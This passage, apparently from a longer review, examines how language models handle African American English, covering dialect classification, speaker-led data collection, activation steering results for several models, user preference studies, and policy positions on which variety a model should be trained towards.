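Both methods require someone to decide where one variety ends and another begins. Magnusson and colleagues based most of these divisions on existing labels, such as the name of a Reddit forum. For the tweets, they used earlier research that combined users' locations with census data about who lived there. That method measures where people live more directly than how they write.

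AAE speakers don't always accept the result. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 228 Black Americans to rate short texts, including the endings of tweets from a collection of AAE, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The tweet endings averaged −0.57 on whether they contained features of AAE and −0.30 on whether they sounded like something a Black American would say. Transcribed interviews with Black Americans averaged 0.18 and 0.39. The dialect forms may have been in the first half of the tweets, which the raters saw but were not judging. Still, a researcher who used the endings as samples of AAE would be using text that raters tended not to recognise as AAE. Classifiers make similar mistakes in web corpora, where Deas and colleagues found that many documents labelled as AAE were lists of search terms.

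The raters also gave transcripts of radio interviews in standard English a slightly positive score, 0.15, for sounding like something a Black American would say. Sandoval and colleagues take this as a sign that many Black Americans use both varieties. A system that assigns each person to one dialect will be wrong part of the time about anyone who uses both.

Sorting writers by dialect creates a further risk, because a classifier that can pick the right comparison group for an AAE writer would also help an employer or a police force single out people who are probably Black. Letting writers choose their own comparison group avoids this, although a few will choose whichever group makes their writing look best.

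### Collecting text with the people who speak the variety

If classifiers are bad at finding AAE, developers can ask AAE speakers to help choose the training text. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues point out in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) that existing collections of AAE are often out of date and miss regional differences. Speakers could fill these gaps, reject caricatures and set conditions on how others use the text.

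The work is large but manageable. If 228 people split the 70,000 AAE documents in the earlier example of a billion-document corpus, with one reader per document, each would read about 300. Finding those documents among the billion is harder.

Speakers will also disagree with each other, as they did about stereotypes when three of them checked web documents for Deas and colleagues. If a project had only a few advisers, they would replace an engineer's taste with their own. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had its tweets checked by three speakers from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, and it names Southern speakers as the next group to include. Larger panels cost more, but they let developers see where speakers disagree and keep texts that only some of them dislike.

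Consent matters as well as quality. Researchers usually take tweets and forum posts from public datasets without asking the writers again, as Magnusson and colleagues did. People who posted for their friends may object if a company uses their words to sell a chatbot that imitates them. Collecting new text from paid volunteers would avoid this problem, but people who know they are supplying samples of AAE may exaggerate it.

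One could test whether speakers' involvement improves a model by training one copy on AAE text chosen by a classifier and another on an equal amount chosen by speakers. AAE speakers who had no part in the selection could then compare the two models.

### Changing a model's preference while it runs

Developers can shift a model's preference between dialects without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* does this with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state as it processes text.

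For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers gave six models the AAE and SAE beginnings of 7,000 tweets and subtracted the SAE hidden state from the AAE one at each layer. The average difference, scaled to a length of 1, is the "dialect direction" $\hat v_l$ for layer *l*.

They then looked for the layers that most affect the choice of dialect. They added random noise to the model's representation of words such as "finna", restored the original hidden state at one layer at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved the model towards the AAE ending. They kept the four layers with the largest effect. When the model runs, they change the hidden state *h* at each of these layers to

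$$h'_l=h_l+\beta\,w_l\,\hat v_l$$

where the weight $w_l$ is larger for layers with a larger effect and β sets the overall strength. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a likelihood penalty.) They chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs of tweets and tested it on 2,000 others. The table shows how often the models then chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning, and how the gap in loss between matched AAE and SAE texts changed.

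| Model | Chose the AAE ending, before and after | Gap in nats per token, before and after | Rise in SAE perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% → 58% | 1.53 → 1.35 | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 33% → 57% | 1.43 → 1.21 | 19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30% → 50% | 1.27 → 1.17 | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 44% → 66% | 1.63 → 1.55 | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% → 61% | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% → 65% | 1.47 → 1.41 | 1.3% |

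Steering changed the models' choices by 18 to 24 percentage points. Further training on texts with matching dialects, the strongest alternative in the study, changed them by only 6 to 12. When the beginning was in SAE, the steered models still chose the SAE ending nearly as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

The gap in loss narrowed much less, by 0.07 to 0.21 nats. Steering evidently makes a model more likely to continue in AAE without much improving its predictions of which AAE words come next. Phi-3 had the largest reduction, but about 0.18 of its 0.21 nats came from worse predictions of SAE. Someone who looked only at the gap would count that as progress, which is a good reason to report the loss for each variety separately.

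Too much steering does more damage to the model's handling of SAE. On the tuning data, Phi-4 at the strongest setting chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 70 per cent of the time. But its perplexity on SAE rose from 26.5 to 45.2, and the rate at which it chose the SAE ending after an SAE beginning fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

Three AAE speakers also compared steered and unsteered endings for 200 AAE beginnings, without being told which was which. The steered ending matched the writer's dialect better in 73 per cent of their judgements, and the unsteered one in 10 per cent. They called 35 per cent of the unsteered endings exaggerated, but only 5 per cent of the steered ones. These differences are large, but the raters belonged to the research team and could often have guessed which ending was steered from the amount of AAE in it, so raters from outside the team would provide stronger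 evidence.

Steering requires access to a model's internal states, so users of most commercial chatbots can't apply it themselves. The paper also warns that reversing the direction could strengthen the preference for SAE. The method doesn't specify how often a model should continue in AAE, which depends on what its users want.

### What speakers want from a chatbot

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students who regularly used AAE to rate written dialogues between a person and a chatbot playing parts such as a doctor, teacher or companion. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's replies with low, medium or high amounts of AAE. The students rated the SAE version best on every characteristic, with especially large margins for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The versions with the most AAE did worst.

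This doesn't show that the students would dislike good AAE. The heaviest versions averaged more than three respellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, and Finch and colleagues think the respellings made those versions seem exaggerated and offensive. The chatbot was supposed to sound like a middle-aged woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man. The students read finished dialogues without taking part in them, and the researchers rewrote only the chatbot's turns, so the students weren't judging how a chatbot should answer someone who had written to it in AAE.

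The results differed for speech. Eight students, some of whom had also rated the written dialogues, preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice. They gave the best ratings to the African American voice with standard wording. When the wording included a little AAE, they still rated that voice warmer and more similar to themselves than the standard voice, but a lot of AAE again lowered most ratings.

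In a separate survey by Sandoval and colleagues, 104 Black Americans considered situations such as asking an assistant for help, writing an email and sending a text message. They mostly wanted the system either to use standard English or to let them switch between standard English and their own dialect. They preferred standard English most strongly in formal settings such as email, and were more willing to let the system detect and follow their dialect in text messages.

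The raters in the same study found AAE from three language models about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech, and on average neither mocking nor offensive. The models had seen examples of real AAE and were continuing an AAE speaker's words, which may explain why they did better than the chatbots in *Finding A Voice*. But some of the generated text was rated worse. Llama's endings for tweets scored 0.14 for mocking, compared with −0.79 for the human endings. One rater strongly agreed that a passage from another model, full of spellings such as "tuh" and "mah", made fun of Black speech.

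The smallest study gives the most detail about how people feel. Basoah and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants said it was hurtful and alienating when the tools corrected names and expressions common in Black communities. They were also uneasy when a tool imitated AAE, because the imitation seemed to rest on assumptions about them. Yet many valued the tools' help in sounding more professional. The researchers recruited some participants through their own social networks, so we can't infer from the study how common these reactions are.

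### Understanding, accepting and writing

These results no longer seem contradictory if we distinguish three ways a chatbot can support AAE. It *understands* AAE if it works out what the user means and completes the task as well as it would in SAE. It *accepts* AAE if it leaves the user's forms alone unless asked to change them. It *writes* AAE if it uses the dialect in its own replies. Some participants in these studies apparently wanted the first two and disliked the third.

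Developers can train each ability separately. To improve understanding, they can pair questions in AAE with answers in standard English and compute the loss only on the answers. This trains the model to interpret "she be working" correctly without directly training it to produce the phrase. To improve acceptance in an editing tool, they can reward the model for fixing a typing error in an AAE message while leaving the grammar unchanged. Only writing in AAE requires a model to give AAE a high probability in its own replies. A single perplexity on AAE text mixes these abilities, and a steering method that makes a model continue in AAE mainly addresses writing.

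A user who asks for help writing a job application in standard English should get it. The people Basoah and colleagues interviewed were complaining about corrections they hadn't asked for.

### Three positions on the training target

Some linguists argue that people have come to treat white Americans' usage as standard or neutral, a view that Mire and colleagues cite in their study of reward models. If no variety is neutral, developers should say which one they train towards and justify the choice. This demand is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which variety they should choose. A developer who picked AAE as the default for every user would face the same objection. Mire and colleagues leave the question of how models ought to behave to future work with AAE speakers.

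Someone who cares mainly about measurement could argue that likelihood is acceptable as long as its users declare the population behind it. "This text has a perplexity of 40 under a model trained on newspapers" is true, and readers can check it. But problems arise when people use the number to make decisions. A filter's builders can announce that they prefer pages resembling Wikipedia and still remove most of the AAE from a corpus. The announcement makes their choice easier to criticise but doesn't justify it. If the model was trained on the whole web, the builders may also be unable to describe the population in any detail.

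Others would defend a common standard because so many people use it. The surveys give this view some support, since AAE speakers often want standard English from a chatbot in formal settings. Sandoval and colleagues note that this preference may partly reflect the penalties speakers expect for using AAE, and Finch and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect familiarity with technology that has always used SAE. Developers still have good reason to respect what people want now and to let them change the setting. But wide use justifies only a default for the chatbot's own replies. It doesn't justify misunderstanding AAE, correcting it unasked or deleting it from training data, because none of these helps anyone read standard English.

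These positions are compatible if they apply to different uses of likelihood. Anyone who reports a likelihood should declare the reference population, and anyone who uses it to reward or penalise people's text should also justify choosing that population. Wide use is one possible justification, and it is much stronger for a bank's customer service than for a tool that helps people write to their friends.

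Developers publish documents that describe how they want their chatbots to behave, and these could include a policy on dialect. A useful policy would specify which variety the chatbot uses by default, whether it switches when a user writes in another, and what its editing tools may change without asking. Graders and reward models would need the same instructions. Otherwise, training could reward the chatbot for correcting users' dialect even if the policy is to leave it alone.
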